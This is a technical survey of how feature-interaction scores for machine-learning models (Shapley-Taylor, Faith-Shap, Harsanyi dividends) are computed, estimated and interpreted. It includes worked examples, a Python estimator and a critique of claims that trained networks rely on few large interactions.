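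However, having fewer scores doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. With 100 features and k = 2 there are only 5,050 scores, but exact pair scores average over every coalition of the other features, so they require the model's outputs for all 1.27 × 10^30 subsets of features. Even estimating the scores is impractical if a method must go through every possible group. For that reason, *ProxySPEX* leaves Shapley-Taylor out of its comparison on inputs with hundreds of features, along with other indices whose available estimators list every interaction.

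Exact scores for groups of fewer than k features take much less computation, because each uses only the model's outputs for subsets of that group. At k = 3, scoring all 100 single features and all 4,950 pairs needs 5,051 outputs, counting the empty input, which takes about five seconds at 1,000 calls a second. One more call, for the full input, gives the total of the triple scores, since efficiency fixes the sum of all the scores. Computing how that total divides among the 161,700 triples is the only infeasible step.

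Shapley-Taylor gives an analyst exact effects for small groups and an exact total for everything those groups leave out. This is an advantage over Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf index, where the dividends of large groups enter even the single-feature scores. If the remainder is large, the small groups don't account for the prediction. If it is close to zero, the effects of larger groups may be absent or may cancel out.

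### Lists too long to read

Reading the 5,050 scores for 100 features would take 84 minutes at one second per score, so people look at the largest ones. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how the settings of a training run affect a model's performance, displays interactions as bars in descending order of absolute size. A grid under the bars marks the features in each group.

If such a list is cut off, the remaining scores no longer add up to the prediction. If each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 features scored 0.001, no pair would stand out, but together they would contribute 4.95. Partial sums can also mislead when scores have opposite signs. Sorted by absolute value, the nonzero dividends of "absolutely not good" are −6, 4, −3, 2 and −1, so the running total is −6, −2, −5, −3, −4. The total after two terms is only half of the true score of −4, and adding the third term overshoots it.

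A limit on group size can also make a large effect rank below a smaller one. Suppose ten features have a joint effect of 1 that appears only when all ten are present. At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor divides it among 45 pairs, giving each about 0.022. An unrelated pair with an effect of 0.05 then ranks above all 45, although its effect is a twentieth of the size. Raising k shows more of the large groups, but Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the explanation longer. With 100 features, going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds 161,700 scores.

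### What people make of interaction scores

There seems to be no published user study of Shapley-Taylor scores or Harsanyi dividends. Muschalik and colleagues warn that displays of higher-order interactions could cause "information overload", and say that wider use may require testing explanations with people. Several studies have tested other interaction-based explanations, mostly with few participants and short displays.

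Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Can I trust you more?*, recruited 60 crowd workers to compare two explanations of a sentiment model. One scored the words separately, and the other used one of its bars for a group of interacting words. Five workers judged each of 40 sentences, and the majority preferred the explanation with the interaction for 26 of the sentences (65%). The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, but an exact two-sided test gives about 0.08. The workers also saw only one interaction at a time, and preferring an explanation doesn't show that they understood it.

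To test a method that builds a hierarchy of feature groups, other researchers gave people a task, as *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* describes.

In that 2021 paper, 11 subjects saw explanations from two networks and had to pick the more accurate network. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, this was the only method tested that helped them beat chance. However, one of the networks had randomized weights, which made the task much easier than comparing two trained models. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), nine crowd workers guessed a model's predictions on 100 film reviews from the highest-scoring words or phrases. The researchers limited these phrases to five words because longer ones were not user-friendly.

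Even experts can find interactions hard to interpret. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) reports a test in which five machine-learning experts used a tool that adds features to a plot one at a time. They gave it a usability score of 82 out of 100, but all five struggled with the view that separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with the others, a distinction that pair scores depend on. Three eventually felt that they understood the view.

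The most encouraging results come from *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), in which twelve hospital doctors saw eight plots of how one or two measurements changed a patient's predicted risk of death. The doctors judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on two-feature plots as on one-feature plots. However, they hardly agreed at all on which plots belonged in the model. The researchers had also cut the features from 714 to 34 and then kept only 34 of the 561 possible pairs. The original features would have given about 254,500 pairs.

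In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people to work with sets of written rules and analyzed the 367 who met their criteria. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. A group of interacting features is arguably more like a new concept than another line, so group scores may take longer to absorb than scores for single features. But the longest rule sets in the length experiment had ten lines, so the results are weak evidence about lists of thousands.

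These studies suggest that people can use a few interactions if the display is simple, but ten features with k = 2 already give 55 scores.

### Grouping features

The simplest remedy for all three problems is to use fewer features. Treating each word as a feature gives a review with 15 sentences of 15 words 225 features and about 5 × 10^67 coalitions. If each sentence is one feature, there are only 105 pairs and 32,768 coalitions, which take 33 seconds to evaluate at 1,000 calls a second.

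Some features can be grouped without losing useful information. Software often stores a category such as "country" as a separate yes-or-no column for each country. Masking only some of these columns makes no sense, so treating them all as one feature removes only coalitions that are of no interest.

Other groupings discard information by adding together the dividends of different feature subsets. In the grouped game, a coalition contains either all of a group or none of it, so an effect that needs all of T appears when every group with a member in T is present. The dividend for a set of groups is therefore the sum of the dividends of all the original subsets that have members in each of those groups and in no others.

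For "absolutely not good", there are three ways to merge two of the words:

| Merged words | Score of the merged words | Score of the other word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| "absolutely" and "not" | −1 | 4 | −7 |
| "absolutely" and "good" | 6 | −1 | −9 |

Each row adds up to −4 and describes its own game exactly, but the interaction is −1, −7 or −9 depending on which two words were merged before the analysis. In the first row, the −6 between "not" and "good" is included in the −3 for the merged words, so it isn't visible separately. The −1 is the sum of the +2 that "absolutely" adds to "good" and the three-word dividend of −3, but the row doesn't show that these two effects have opposite signs.

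Grouping by sentence is likely to hide many of the interactions that matter in text. In the sentiment model that Tsang and colleagues studied, an average of 1.3 words separated the words in a detected interaction. Most such pairs would fall inside a single sentence, where sentence scores can't show them. Grouping pixels has a similar problem. Tsang and colleagues reduced photographs to about 30 superpixels (patches of similar neighboring pixels), which still gives about a billion coalitions, and they warned that the interactions they found may partly reflect how the software drew the patches.

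A long document can have too many features for exact analysis even after its words are grouped. *ProxySPEX* uses whole sentences as features for one question-answering task, and each input still has 64 to 128 of them. At 1,000 model calls a second, an exact analysis of just 64 sentences would take about 585 million years.

For medium-sized inputs, an analyst can recover some of the lost detail by scoring the sentences first and then splitting the most important one into words. In the 15-sentence review, the second step takes another 32,768 outputs. It shows how the words in that sentence interact when all the other sentences are present, but not how words interact across sentences. The analyst also has to pick the right sentence to split. "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful" might score close to zero as a unit, so an analyst who splits only high-scoring sentences would miss the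 interactions among its words.

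## Estimating interaction scores from a limited number of model calls

Grouping features permanently loses detail. An analyst who wants to keep every feature separate can instead run the model on a sample of the coalitions and estimate the scores. With 15 features or fewer, sampling is rarely worthwhile because exact scores take at most 32,768 calls. Researchers still test their estimators on inputs of about that size because they can check the estimates against the exact scores.

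### One ordering scores every pair

The simplest estimator for the Shapley-Taylor index averages joint effects over a random sample of orders of the features instead of all of them. At k = 2, only the pair scores need sampling, because the single-feature scores take only n + 1 model calls in total.

Take one order, and a pair whose earlier member is i and whose later member is j. If T contains the features before i, the joint effect uses four outputs: v(T), v(T ∪ {i}), v(T ∪ {j}) and v(T ∪ {i, j}). Each of these coalitions is either an opening stretch of the order or an opening stretch plus one later feature, and there are few of those. An opening stretch of r features can take any of the n − r remaining features as its extra member, which gives n + (n − 1) + … + 1 coalitions in total. The longer opening stretches are already in this count, since adding the next feature in line produces the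 next stretch. The empty coalition makes one more:

calls for one order = n(n + 1)/2 + 1

With 15 features, 121 calls are therefore enough to score all 105 pairs if the program stores the model's outputs. Running the model afresh for every pair would take 4 × 105 = 420 calls. Each later order adds at most 104 new calls, because the empty input, the full input and the 15 single-feature inputs appear in every order. For larger k, one order needs one more call than there are scores for groups of up to k features, which is 576 calls with 15 features and k = 3.

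For "absolutely not good", the order A, N, G uses every output except v(NG):

| Order | AN | AG | NG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, G | 0 | 2 | −9 | −7 |
| G, N, A | −3 | 2 | −6 | −7 |
| Average of the two | −1.5 | 2 | −7.5 | −7 |
| All six orders | −1 | 1 | −7 | −7 |

The total is right from the start, but two orders aren't enough to get the individual pairs right. This program takes any value function `f`, with the coalitions numbered in binary as before, and also reports how many calls it made:

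```python
import random

def pair_scores(f, n, orders):
    known, total = {}, {}

    def v(S):
        if S not in known:
            known[S] = f(S)              # one model call
        return known[S]

    for _ in range(orders):
        order = random.sample(range(n), n)
        T = 0
        for a, i in enumerate(order):
            for j in order[a + 1:]:
                I, J = 1 << i, 1 << j
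                effect = v(T | I | J) - v(T | I) - v(T | J) + v(T)
                total[I | J] = total.get(I | J, 0) + effect
            T |= 1 << i

    return {S: x / orders for S, x in total.items()}, len(known)

table = [0, 0, -1, -1, 4, 6, -3, -4]
print(pair_scores(lambda S: table[S], 3, 10000))
```

With 10,000 orders, each pair score has a standard error of about 0.014.

### When a few orders mislead

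If no group larger than k has a dividend, the joint effect of a pair is the same whatever else is present. Every order then gives the same scores, and a single order is exact. So if two orders disagree, the model must have interactions among more than k features. (The reverse doesn't follow, since two orders can agree by luck.)

This estimator fails for large groups. In any one order, the last k members of a group to arrive receive its whole dividend, and the split becomes even only after averaging over many orders. Suppose the earlier joint effect of 1 that needs ten features occurs in a model with 15. The exact score at k = 2 is about 0.022 for each of the 45 pairs, but one order gives 1 to a single pair and 0 to the other 44. After 27 orders, at least 18 pairs still have a score of 0, and every other pair has at least 1/27, or 0.037. These estimates would suggest that some pairs interact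 and others don't, although all 45 have the same exact score. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true score would take 4,400 orders. Long before that, the program would have stored nearly the whole table of outputs, so the exact formula would have been the better choice.

The Shapley interaction index has a similar estimator, but it updates a pair's score only if the two features are adjacent in the order. With 15 features, one order takes 30 distinct model calls and updates 14 of the 105 pairs.

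### Using each output for every score

Fumagalli and colleagues designed SHAP-IQ so that each model call updates every score. It relies on rearranging the formula for an index. Instead of adding up joint effects, one can add up outputs, because each output enters the score of S exactly once:

I_S = Σ over T ⊆ *N* of (−1)^(|S| − |S ∩ T|) × w(|T ∖ S|) × [ v(T) − v(∅) ]

Here w(t) is the weight that the index gives to the joint effect of S when a particular set of t other features is present. For Shapley-Taylor pairs, w(t) is (2/n) / C(n − 1, t). In this sum, S affects only the weights on the outputs, and a program can compute those weights in advance.

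Each model call can be used in the score of every pair. For example, the output for "absolutely good" is 6, which contributes ⅔ × 6 = 4 to the score of AG. It contributes −⅓ × 6 = −2 to the score of AN, because the input contains A without N, and −2 to the score of NG, because it contains G without N. The three contributions add up to zero because the total of the pair scores depends only on the outputs for the full input, the empty input and the single features.

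SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, multiplies the model's output for each one by the coalition's weight, and divides by the probability of drawing that coalition. The average of the results is an unbiased estimate of the score, and their spread gives a standard error that the analyst can use to decide when to stop. Because the smallest and largest coalitions are few and carry large weights, SHAP-IQ runs all of them and samples only from the sizes in between. With 15 features and k = 2, running the coalitions of size 0, 1, 14 and 15 takes 32 model calls and is enough to keep the total of the Shapley-Taylor scores exact.

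SHAP-IQ's weakness is that its noise depends on the size of the outputs, not the size of the interactions. Suppose each of 15 features adds 1 to the output, with no interactions. One random order gives every pair a score of exactly 0, because the four outputs in each joint effect cancel. SHAP-IQ rarely samples all four, so it gives pairs small nonzero scores, and these errors shrink only as the sample grows. Subtracting v(∅) from every output helps, because a large constant would otherwise add noise to every score.

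In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, SHAP-IQ had clearly lower errors than random orders for both Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index. SHAP-IQ may well be the better method, but these tests exaggerate its lead. One test scored groups of three words in 50 film reviews of 14 words each. The published procedure for random orders counts all eight model calls for each of the 364 joint effects, or 2,912 calls per order, so the largest budget of 16,384 calls covered only five orders. If outputs are stored and reused, an order needs at most 470 calls. The largest budget also equals the number of coalitions of 14 words, so it was enough to compute the scores exactly.

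A version of the method that ran the model on only the smallest and largest coalitions, without random sampling, did surprisingly well. It estimated the scores for single inputs more accurately than the full method.

### How fast the noise grows

Thies and colleagues worked out how bad the noise can get when a method reuses samples in this way. They assume that the analyst first picks a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. If B is the largest absolute output and M the number of samples, the error variance for the Shapley interaction index satisfies

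variance ≤ c × B² / M

For groups of s features, with s at least 2, the factor c grows in proportion to n^(s − 1). For single features it grows only as log n. Their formula gives these values of c:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 47 | 271 |
| 30 | 79 | 719 |
| 100 | 223 | 5,770 |

Suppose a model with 15 features has outputs between −1 and 1, and the analyst samples 1,000 coalitions. The variance of a pair score is then at most 0.047, so its standard error is at most 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 could take about 18,700 samples, more than half the number of possible coalitions. For triples among 100 features, the same precision could take 2.3 million samples.

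The same calculation with the Shapley-Taylor weights gives a factor of about 71 for pairs among 15 features, so the Shapley-Taylor index is somewhat noisier under this sampling scheme. This factor also grows in proportion to n.

The bound describes a worst case, and real errors are usually smaller. Thies and colleagues show that a model with the same output for every coalition reaches the bound, and SHAP-IQ has no error on that model because it subtracts v(∅) first. The bound's growth with n and s matters more, because a sample size that works for pairs may be far too small for triples.

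### Fitting the scores by regression

Faith-Shap is the best-fitting formula under a particular weighting of the coalitions, so regression is the natural way to estimate it. The analyst draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to those weights, runs the model on them, and finds the scores that best reproduce the outputs, again using every call to estimate every score.

Regression needs at least as many different coalitions as there are scores, and preferably many more. Suppose we have every output for the three-word phrase except v(NG). At k = 2 there are six scores and six outputs from non-empty coalitions, so the formula fits every output exactly. The pair scores are 0, 2 and −9, the same as the order A, N, G gives. They match because one random order provides just enough outputs to determine the single and pair scores, with none left over to average out the effects of larger groups.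 Adding the missing output changes the pair scores to the exact Faith-Shap values of −1.5, 0.5 and −7.5.

The size of the regression problem is the main obstacle. With 100 features and k = 2, an ordinary computer can solve for the 5,050 scores. With k = 3, there are 166,750 scores, and a square table of that width takes about 222 gigabytes. SHAP-IQ lets the analyst save effort by estimating only a few of the scores, but the regression has to fit all of them together. The regression's errors are also harder to analyze, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that its theory is still poorly understood.

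In 2023, a group of researchers considered it unlikely that the Shapley interaction index or Shapley-Taylor had a regression form of its own. A year later, mostly the same researchers published one for the Shapley interaction index, called KernelSHAP-IQ. It fits the single-feature scores first, then fits the pair scores to what the single-feature scores leave unexplained. The researchers proved that this works for pairs and conjectured that it works for larger groups of features. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but say that it needs an impractical number of samples when there are many large groups to fit.

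Regression estimated Faith-Shap more accurately than SHAP-IQ did on the film reviews, but SHAP-IQ was more accurate on an artificial model with 30 features. That model was a sum of 50 unanimity games whose groups could be of any size, so most of its dividends belonged to groups that a formula for pairs can't represent. This probably explains why regression was less accurate there, since it treats everything outside its formula as noise.

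### An early comparison

*Faith-Shap*, which predates SHAP-IQ, has the most detailed early count of model calls. It used 50 film reviews of 15 words each and a BERT language model that estimated the probability that a review was positive. It masked words by deleting them. It ran the model on all 32,768 coalitions of each review to get the exact pair scores, then counted how many calls each estimator needed to bring its average squared error per pair below 0.001. It repeated this with 20 random seeds, and did the same for a model of bank marketing data with 17 features.

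| Index | Estimator | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| Faith-Shap | regression | 887 | 894 |

Faith-Shap needed less than a third as many calls on the reviews and about an eighth as many on the bank data, and it did better at finding the ten strongest pairs. But the researchers judged each index against its own exact scores and used the slower kind of estimator for two of the three, so the table compares estimators as much as indices. The table doesn't show that 887 calls would be too few for Shapley-Taylor with a better estimator.

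The regression also had the advantage of using a lasso, which adds a penalty for large scores and pushes small ones to zero. This works well when most pairs hardly interact, but it can be badly wrong when many small interactions add up, and the error threshold wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose ten of the 15 words have a joint effect of 0.5 that appears only when all ten are present. The exact Faith-Shap score is then about 0.027 for each of the 45 pairs among them. Setting all 105 pair scores to zero misses the interaction completely, yet the average squared error is only about 0.0003, below the threshold of 0.001.

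### Exact scores from the model's structure

Exact scores can become affordable when the analyst knows something about how the model works.

The simplest case is a model in which no group of more than d features has a dividend. The outputs for coalitions of up to d features then determine all the dividends, and therefore all the interaction scores and remaining outputs. With 100 features and d = 3, that takes 166,751 calls, or just under three minutes at 1,000 calls a second. The analyst usually doesn't know d in advance, but can test a guess by predicting the outputs for some larger coalitions and comparing them with the model's actual outputs.

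Graph neural networks have a built-in limit of this kind. They process items joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule, and in each layer an item receives information only from its direct neighbors. After three layers, an item's value depends only on items within three steps of it. If the network then adds up the items' values to make its prediction, a group can have a nonzero dividend only if it fits inside the neighborhood of a single item. For a chain of 30 atoms and three layers, each neighborhood has at most seven atoms, so at most 30 × 2^7 = 3,840 calls are needed, compared with about a billion for the full table. GraphSHAP-IQ, a method from 2025, uses this limit to compute exact scores for the original network, and Thies and colleagues use it to get their reference scores on graphs. The method doesn't reduce the number of calls if the items are so densely linked that one neighborhood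 covers the whole graph, and the argument fails if the last step isn't a simple sum.

If the value function is a tensor train, the chain of small matrices described earlier, Hasegawa and Okada's method gives scores that are exact for the model. They also prove that, for a fixed k and with enough parallel processors, the number of steps for one Shapley-Taylor score grows only as (log n)². Kim and Lee's TT-FSI instead uses a tensor train to compress the formula that turns outputs into Faith-Shap scores. This is exact for any model and reduces the arithmetic and memory needed, but it still requires all 2^n outputs, which limits it to about twenty features.

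*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) extends the idea to ordinary neural networks. Its method, TN-SHAP, trains a small tensor network to approximate the model near the input, then computes the scores from the tensor network. The tensor network accepts fractions, so a feature can be half present. If every other feature is present to degree t, the joint effect of a pair is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 2, so n − 1 values of t determine it. Each value takes four runs of the tensor network, so scoring a pair takes 4(n − 1) runs instead of 2^n.

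In the three-word example, the joint effect of "absolutely" and "good" is 2 − 3t, a line determined by its values at t = 0 and t = 1. The score is the average of this line over t, weighted according to the chosen index.

These scores are exact only for the imitation. If the imitation is off by at most ε on every coalition, a pair score can be off by up to 4ε and a triple score by up to 8ε. An error of 0.05 could therefore shift a pair score by 0.2, and confirming the size of ε would require running the model on every coalition. Heidari and colleagues tested accuracy on small networks with eight to ten features, using about 250 calls to fit an imitation that they then used for 100 similar inputs. On a diabetes dataset, they compared the estimates with the exact scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction and 0 for no relation. The method worked for single features,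 whose scores are ordinary Shapley values (0.99), was mediocre for pairs (0.64) and failed for triples (0.14).

KernelSHAP-IQ did no better on pairs in the same test, reaching 0.63 with 1,000 calls, and took about nine times as long as TN-SHAP, even counting the time to train the imitation. But that baseline looks wrong, because a model with ten features has only 1,024 coalitions, so 1,000 well-chosen calls should give almost exact scores. Its single-feature scores even got slightly worse when the number of calls rose from 100 to 1,000. TN-SHAP's speed advantage is clearer on artificial functions that a tensor network can represent exactly, where it took 20 milliseconds for 50 features and KernelSHAP-IQ took 447. The researchers also went up to 100 features, but there they only tested whether the method could find the important single features.

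HarsanyiNet (Chen et al., 2023) instead changes the network so that its dividends are easy to compute. Each hidden unit is connected to a chosen set of units in the layer below and is active only if all of them are. Each unit is therefore an AND of some set of input features, and the network's output is a weighted sum of its units. The dividend of a group is the total contribution of the units whose features are exactly that group. One run of the network produces the prediction and all its non-zero dividends. Splitting the dividend of each group larger than k equally among its subsets of size k then gives the Shapley-Taylor scores for any k.

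The dividends are exact for HarsanyiNet, but they don't apply to a network already trained in the usual way. To use this method, a developer has to train a HarsanyiNet from the start and accept its restrictions. For example, it can't have more non-zero dividends than units, so it suits problems that a modest number of ANDs can describe.

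## Whether trained networks have only a few large dividends

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which developed HarsanyiNet, holds that even an ordinary well-trained network's output on an input comes mostly from a few large dividends. The group treats each large dividend as a primitive inference pattern, or basic unit of the network's reasoning. If this is right, a person could read a short list of dividends and ignore the rest, and a program could search for the large ones without running the model on every coalition.

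### Counting the large dividends

Ren, Li and colleagues, who proposed reading dividends as ANDs, found that 10 to 100 patterns were enough to approximate the output of most networks they studied. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) called a dividend "salient" if its absolute value was more than 5% of the largest absolute value for the same input, and found about 20 to 80 salient dividends per input. They tested networks ranging from small fully connected ones to image classifiers such as ResNet, on tasks that included judging tic-tac-toe endgames, recognizing a handwritten 3, spotting eyeglasses in photographs and classifying 3D shapes.

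Using each pixel as a feature would have made an exact count infeasible, so for some of the data the features were eight to ten parts that people had marked on each input, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares and therefore 512 subsets, so 20 to 80 subsets would be 4% to 16% of the total.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, counted dividends in three language models with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model predicted the next word of a passage, and v was the log-odds of that word. The features were ten meaningful words from each passage, which gave 1,024 subsets. On average, 29 to 51 of these were salient, depending on the model. The model with the lowest average had a standard deviation of 52, so some passages must have had well over 100 salient subsets.

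In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 50 to 150 large terms per prompt for newer language models, again with ten words. They count OR terms as well as ANDs, so there are about twice as many candidate terms.

### Fitting ANDs and ORs together

Adding OR terms to the ANDs avoids the long list of dividends that a single OR produces. To fit both kinds of term, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, split each output into two parts:

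v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T

v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T

There is one adjustable number γ_T for each coalition T. The AND terms are the dividends of v_and. The OR term for a non-empty set S is

−Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_or(*N* ∖ T)

A program then picks the γ's that minimize the sum of the terms' absolute values, but this doesn't always single out one description. For "absolutely not good", the smallest possible sum is 16, and these two descriptions both reach it:

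| Term | ANDs only | ANDs and an OR |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −5 |
| "good" | 4 | 0 |
| "absolutely" and "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not" and "good" | −6 | −2 |
| all three words | −3 | −3 |
| "not" or "good" | 0 | 4 |

Both reproduce all eight outputs exactly with five terms. The first gives "good" its own term of 4, while the second gives it none and makes "not" five times as negative. Any OR weight between 0 and 4 gives the same sum, so the method gives no basis for choosing among these descriptions.

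*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* reports the same problem in practice. The researchers fitted the split twice to the language model BERT on one sentence, starting from different values of γ. Only 21% of the 100 largest interactions appeared in both fits. The researchers attribute this to local minima, but the sum of absolute values is a convex function of the γ's, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The two fits must have reached nearly equal sums, as in the table, or at least one of them stopped early.

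The method also allows a small error in each output, to absorb noise. Li and Zhang suggest up to 5% of |v(*N*) − v(∅)|, and Lou and colleagues allow 1%. These errors can add up, because a five-word dividend adds and subtracts 32 outputs. Changing each output by 5% of |v(*N*) − v(∅)| could shift that dividend by up to 1.6 times |v(*N*) − v(∅)|. For a ten-word dividend, even 1% errors could shift it by up to about ten times that amount. The fit can therefore remove real interactions among many words along with the noise.

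Still, the fit can't find a short description for every table. With ten features and random outputs, an exact description would almost certainly need at least 1,024 AND and OR terms, since fewer terms can match only a negligible share of all possible tables. Ren, Gao and colleagues got their counts of 29 to 51 using ANDs alone, although they too removed noise first. So the short lists do reflect some structure in the networks, though this doesn't show what kind.

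### A relative threshold and ten chosen words

A list of large dividends can be short even when no particular combination of features has a special effect on the model's output. Suppose a model with ten features outputs 1.1 to the power of the number of features present, so each additional feature raises the output by 10%, whichever features are already there. Each group of s features then has a dividend of 0.1^s, which is 0.1 for single features, 0.01 for pairs and 0.001 for triples. Only the single features and pairs exceed 5% of the largest dividend. That makes 55 large dividends out of 1,023, well within the range that Zhang's group reports for real networks.

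The other 968 dividends in this example add up to 9% of the total change in output. They could add up to far more in another model, because the rule compares each dividend only with the largest one, regardless of how many small ones there are. A better test is how well the large dividends alone reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs.

Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the threshold by arguing that most dividends below it are exactly zero. They consider it unrealistic for a sum of so many outputs to be very small but not zero. The example shows that any smooth response to the number of features can easily produce very small, nonzero dividends.

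Masking only ten words also makes interactions appear to involve fewer words than they do. The passages had at least 30 words, and the unselected words always stayed in place. The dividend of a selected group therefore includes the dividends of all the larger groups that add only unselected words to it. An effect that needs twelve words, two of them selected, is counted as a pair. The dividend of "absolutely" and "good" similarly changes from 2 to −1 if "not" always stays in place.

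The choice of baseline also affects how many dividends are large. Ren, Li and colleagues sometimes adjusted the baseline values to get fewer large dividends, but only within a tenth of a standard deviation of each feature's average.

The practical value of the claim depends on how the number of large dividends grows with the number of features. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) puts it at the order of n^κ/τ, where τ is the threshold and κ is between 0.9 and 1.2. With κ = 1.2, going from ten features to twenty would multiply the count by 2.3, while the number of subsets grows 1,024-fold. But the range for κ comes from experiments, and exact counts on about ten features can't confirm that κ stays this low for a hundred.

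All these counts come from Zhang's group. Independent counts, with the baseline, threshold and tolerance fixed in advance, would be much stronger evidence.

### The sparsity theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues also tried to prove that large dividends must be rare. Let ū_s be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions of s features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. No group of more than M features has a dividend, where M is less than n.
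2. ū_s never falls as s rises, so the network becomes more confident on average as more of the input is visible.
3. Confidence doesn't collapse under masking: ū_r ≥ (r/s)^p × ū_s whenever r ≤ s, for some positive number p. With p = 1, an input with half its features masked keeps at least half of the increase on average.

The proof works with totals. Let A_r be the sum of the dividends of all groups of r features.

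1. A given group of r features lies inside a random coalition of s features with probability C(s, r)/C(n, r). The average output is therefore ū_s = Σ over r of A_r × C(s, r)/C(n, r). For "absolutely not good", the totals are 3, −4 and −3, so ū₂ = 3 × ⅔ − 4 × ⅓ = ⅔, which is indeed the average of −1, 6 and −3.
2. Conditions 2 and 3 together keep every average between 0 and s^p × ū₁.
3. By condition 1, there are only M totals, and the averages for the largest coalitions determine all of them. Limits on the averages therefore limit the totals, and the authors show that each A_r is at most of the order of n^(p + δ) × ū₁. Here δ is a correction to the exponent.
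4. Let R_r be the number of groups of r features whose dividends reach the threshold τ. Their absolute values add up to at least τ × R_r. Let η_r be the share of the dividends of size r that survives cancellation, meaning their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. Then

R_r ≤ |A_r| / (τ × |η_r|)

When p is small and n is large, this is far smaller than C(n, r), provided η_r isn't close to zero and δ stays small.

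The provision about η_r amounts to a fourth condition. Suppose a model has twenty features, each with a dividend of 1, and that half of the 15,504 groups of five features have a dividend of +1 and the other half −1. The five-feature dividends cancel in every average, so ū_s = s, and the model meets all three conditions with M = 5 and p = 1. Yet it has 15,524 dividends of equal magnitude. Ren, Gao and colleagues treat near-cancellation as a separate case and acknowledge that the bound is then much higher.

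Another weakness is that the upper bound on the correction δ depends on the totals A_r, so computing the exponent requires already knowing something about the dividends that the theorem is meant to bound.

For the language models, the bound came to between 184 and 293, several times the actual numbers of large dividends. This comparison doesn't test the theorem, though, because |A_r|/|η_r| is the sum of the absolute dividends of groups of r features. Dividing that sum by τ gives an upper bound on the number of large dividends in any table of outputs, whether or not the three conditions hold.

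### How far language models meet the conditions

In these experiments with ten words, the researchers set M to 9, so the first condition ruled out only the dividend of all ten words together. They show that groups of many words have dividends near zero, but only after fitting ANDs and ORs and removing noise of up to 4% of the total change from each output. Removing that much noise can hide the dividends of large groups.

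The second condition held for most passages:

| Model | Passages that met condition 2 | Average large dividends, condition met | Average large dividends, condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 |

These percentages are probably too high for text in general. The researchers dropped passages where the model predicted a word such as "the", and passages where revealing the ten words raised the log-odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. A passage whose words hardly help the prediction is more likely to break the condition.

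Negation can also violate the condition that the average must not fall as words are added. For "absolutely not good", the averages for zero, one, two and three words are 0, 1, ⅔ and −4, so the average falls after the first word. Reversing the sign, to measure confidence that the phrase is negative, gives 0, −1, −⅔ and 4, which also violates the condition because the first word lowers the average.

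The passages that failed still had at most 80 large dividends on average, out of 1,024. This supports the claim that large dividends are few, but also suggests that the theorem doesn't give the main reason.

For the third condition, p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. Any positive, rising averages satisfy the condition for some large enough p, so the important result is that p was low. For contrast, the researchers trained a small network to tell whether a string of ten digits contains an odd number of 1's, and its p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They expect sparsity to fail for tasks like this one, which depend on every feature, and also for periodic functions and ORs of many features.

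### The same interactions in other inputs and networks

A few large dividends would be more convincing as patterns of reasoning if the same ones recurred. Li and Zhang suggest that a dividend might be only a mathematical transformation of the output, with no meaning of its own, and they tested this in three ways.

For inputs of the same category, a list of the 30 to 100 subsets that most often had large dividends covered more than 60% to 80% of the large dividends on an average input. For nine features, a random list of 100 subsets would cover about 20%. The features had to correspond from one input to the next, so that the front wheel, for example, was always the same feature. This isn't possible for ordinary sentences.

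A subset's large dividends also tended to keep the same sign from one input to another. On average, more than 80% of a subset's large dividends had the same sign, meaning that they all raised the score or all lowered it. This share can't go below 50%, because it counts whichever sign is more common.

Between two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's large dividends were also large in the other, and the overlap was highest for the largest dividends. For randomly chosen subsets, the overlap was usually below 5%. That baseline is too easy to beat, because large dividends may be concentrated in small groups, and two networks that agreed only on which single features matter would exceed it. Random subsets of the same sizes as those with large dividends would be a fairer baseline.

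When Li and Zhang trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise, fewer of the large dividends carried over between inputs. Transfer is therefore not guaranteed, which makes the positive results more informative.

Ren, Li and colleagues found less agreement when they used a measure that compares the sizes of the dividends. It is 1 if two networks have dividends of identical strength and 0 if they have none in common. Pairs of five-layer networks with the same design but different starting weights scored 0.25 to 0.38 on three datasets. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the scores to between 0.47 and 0.63 and made the dividends sparser.

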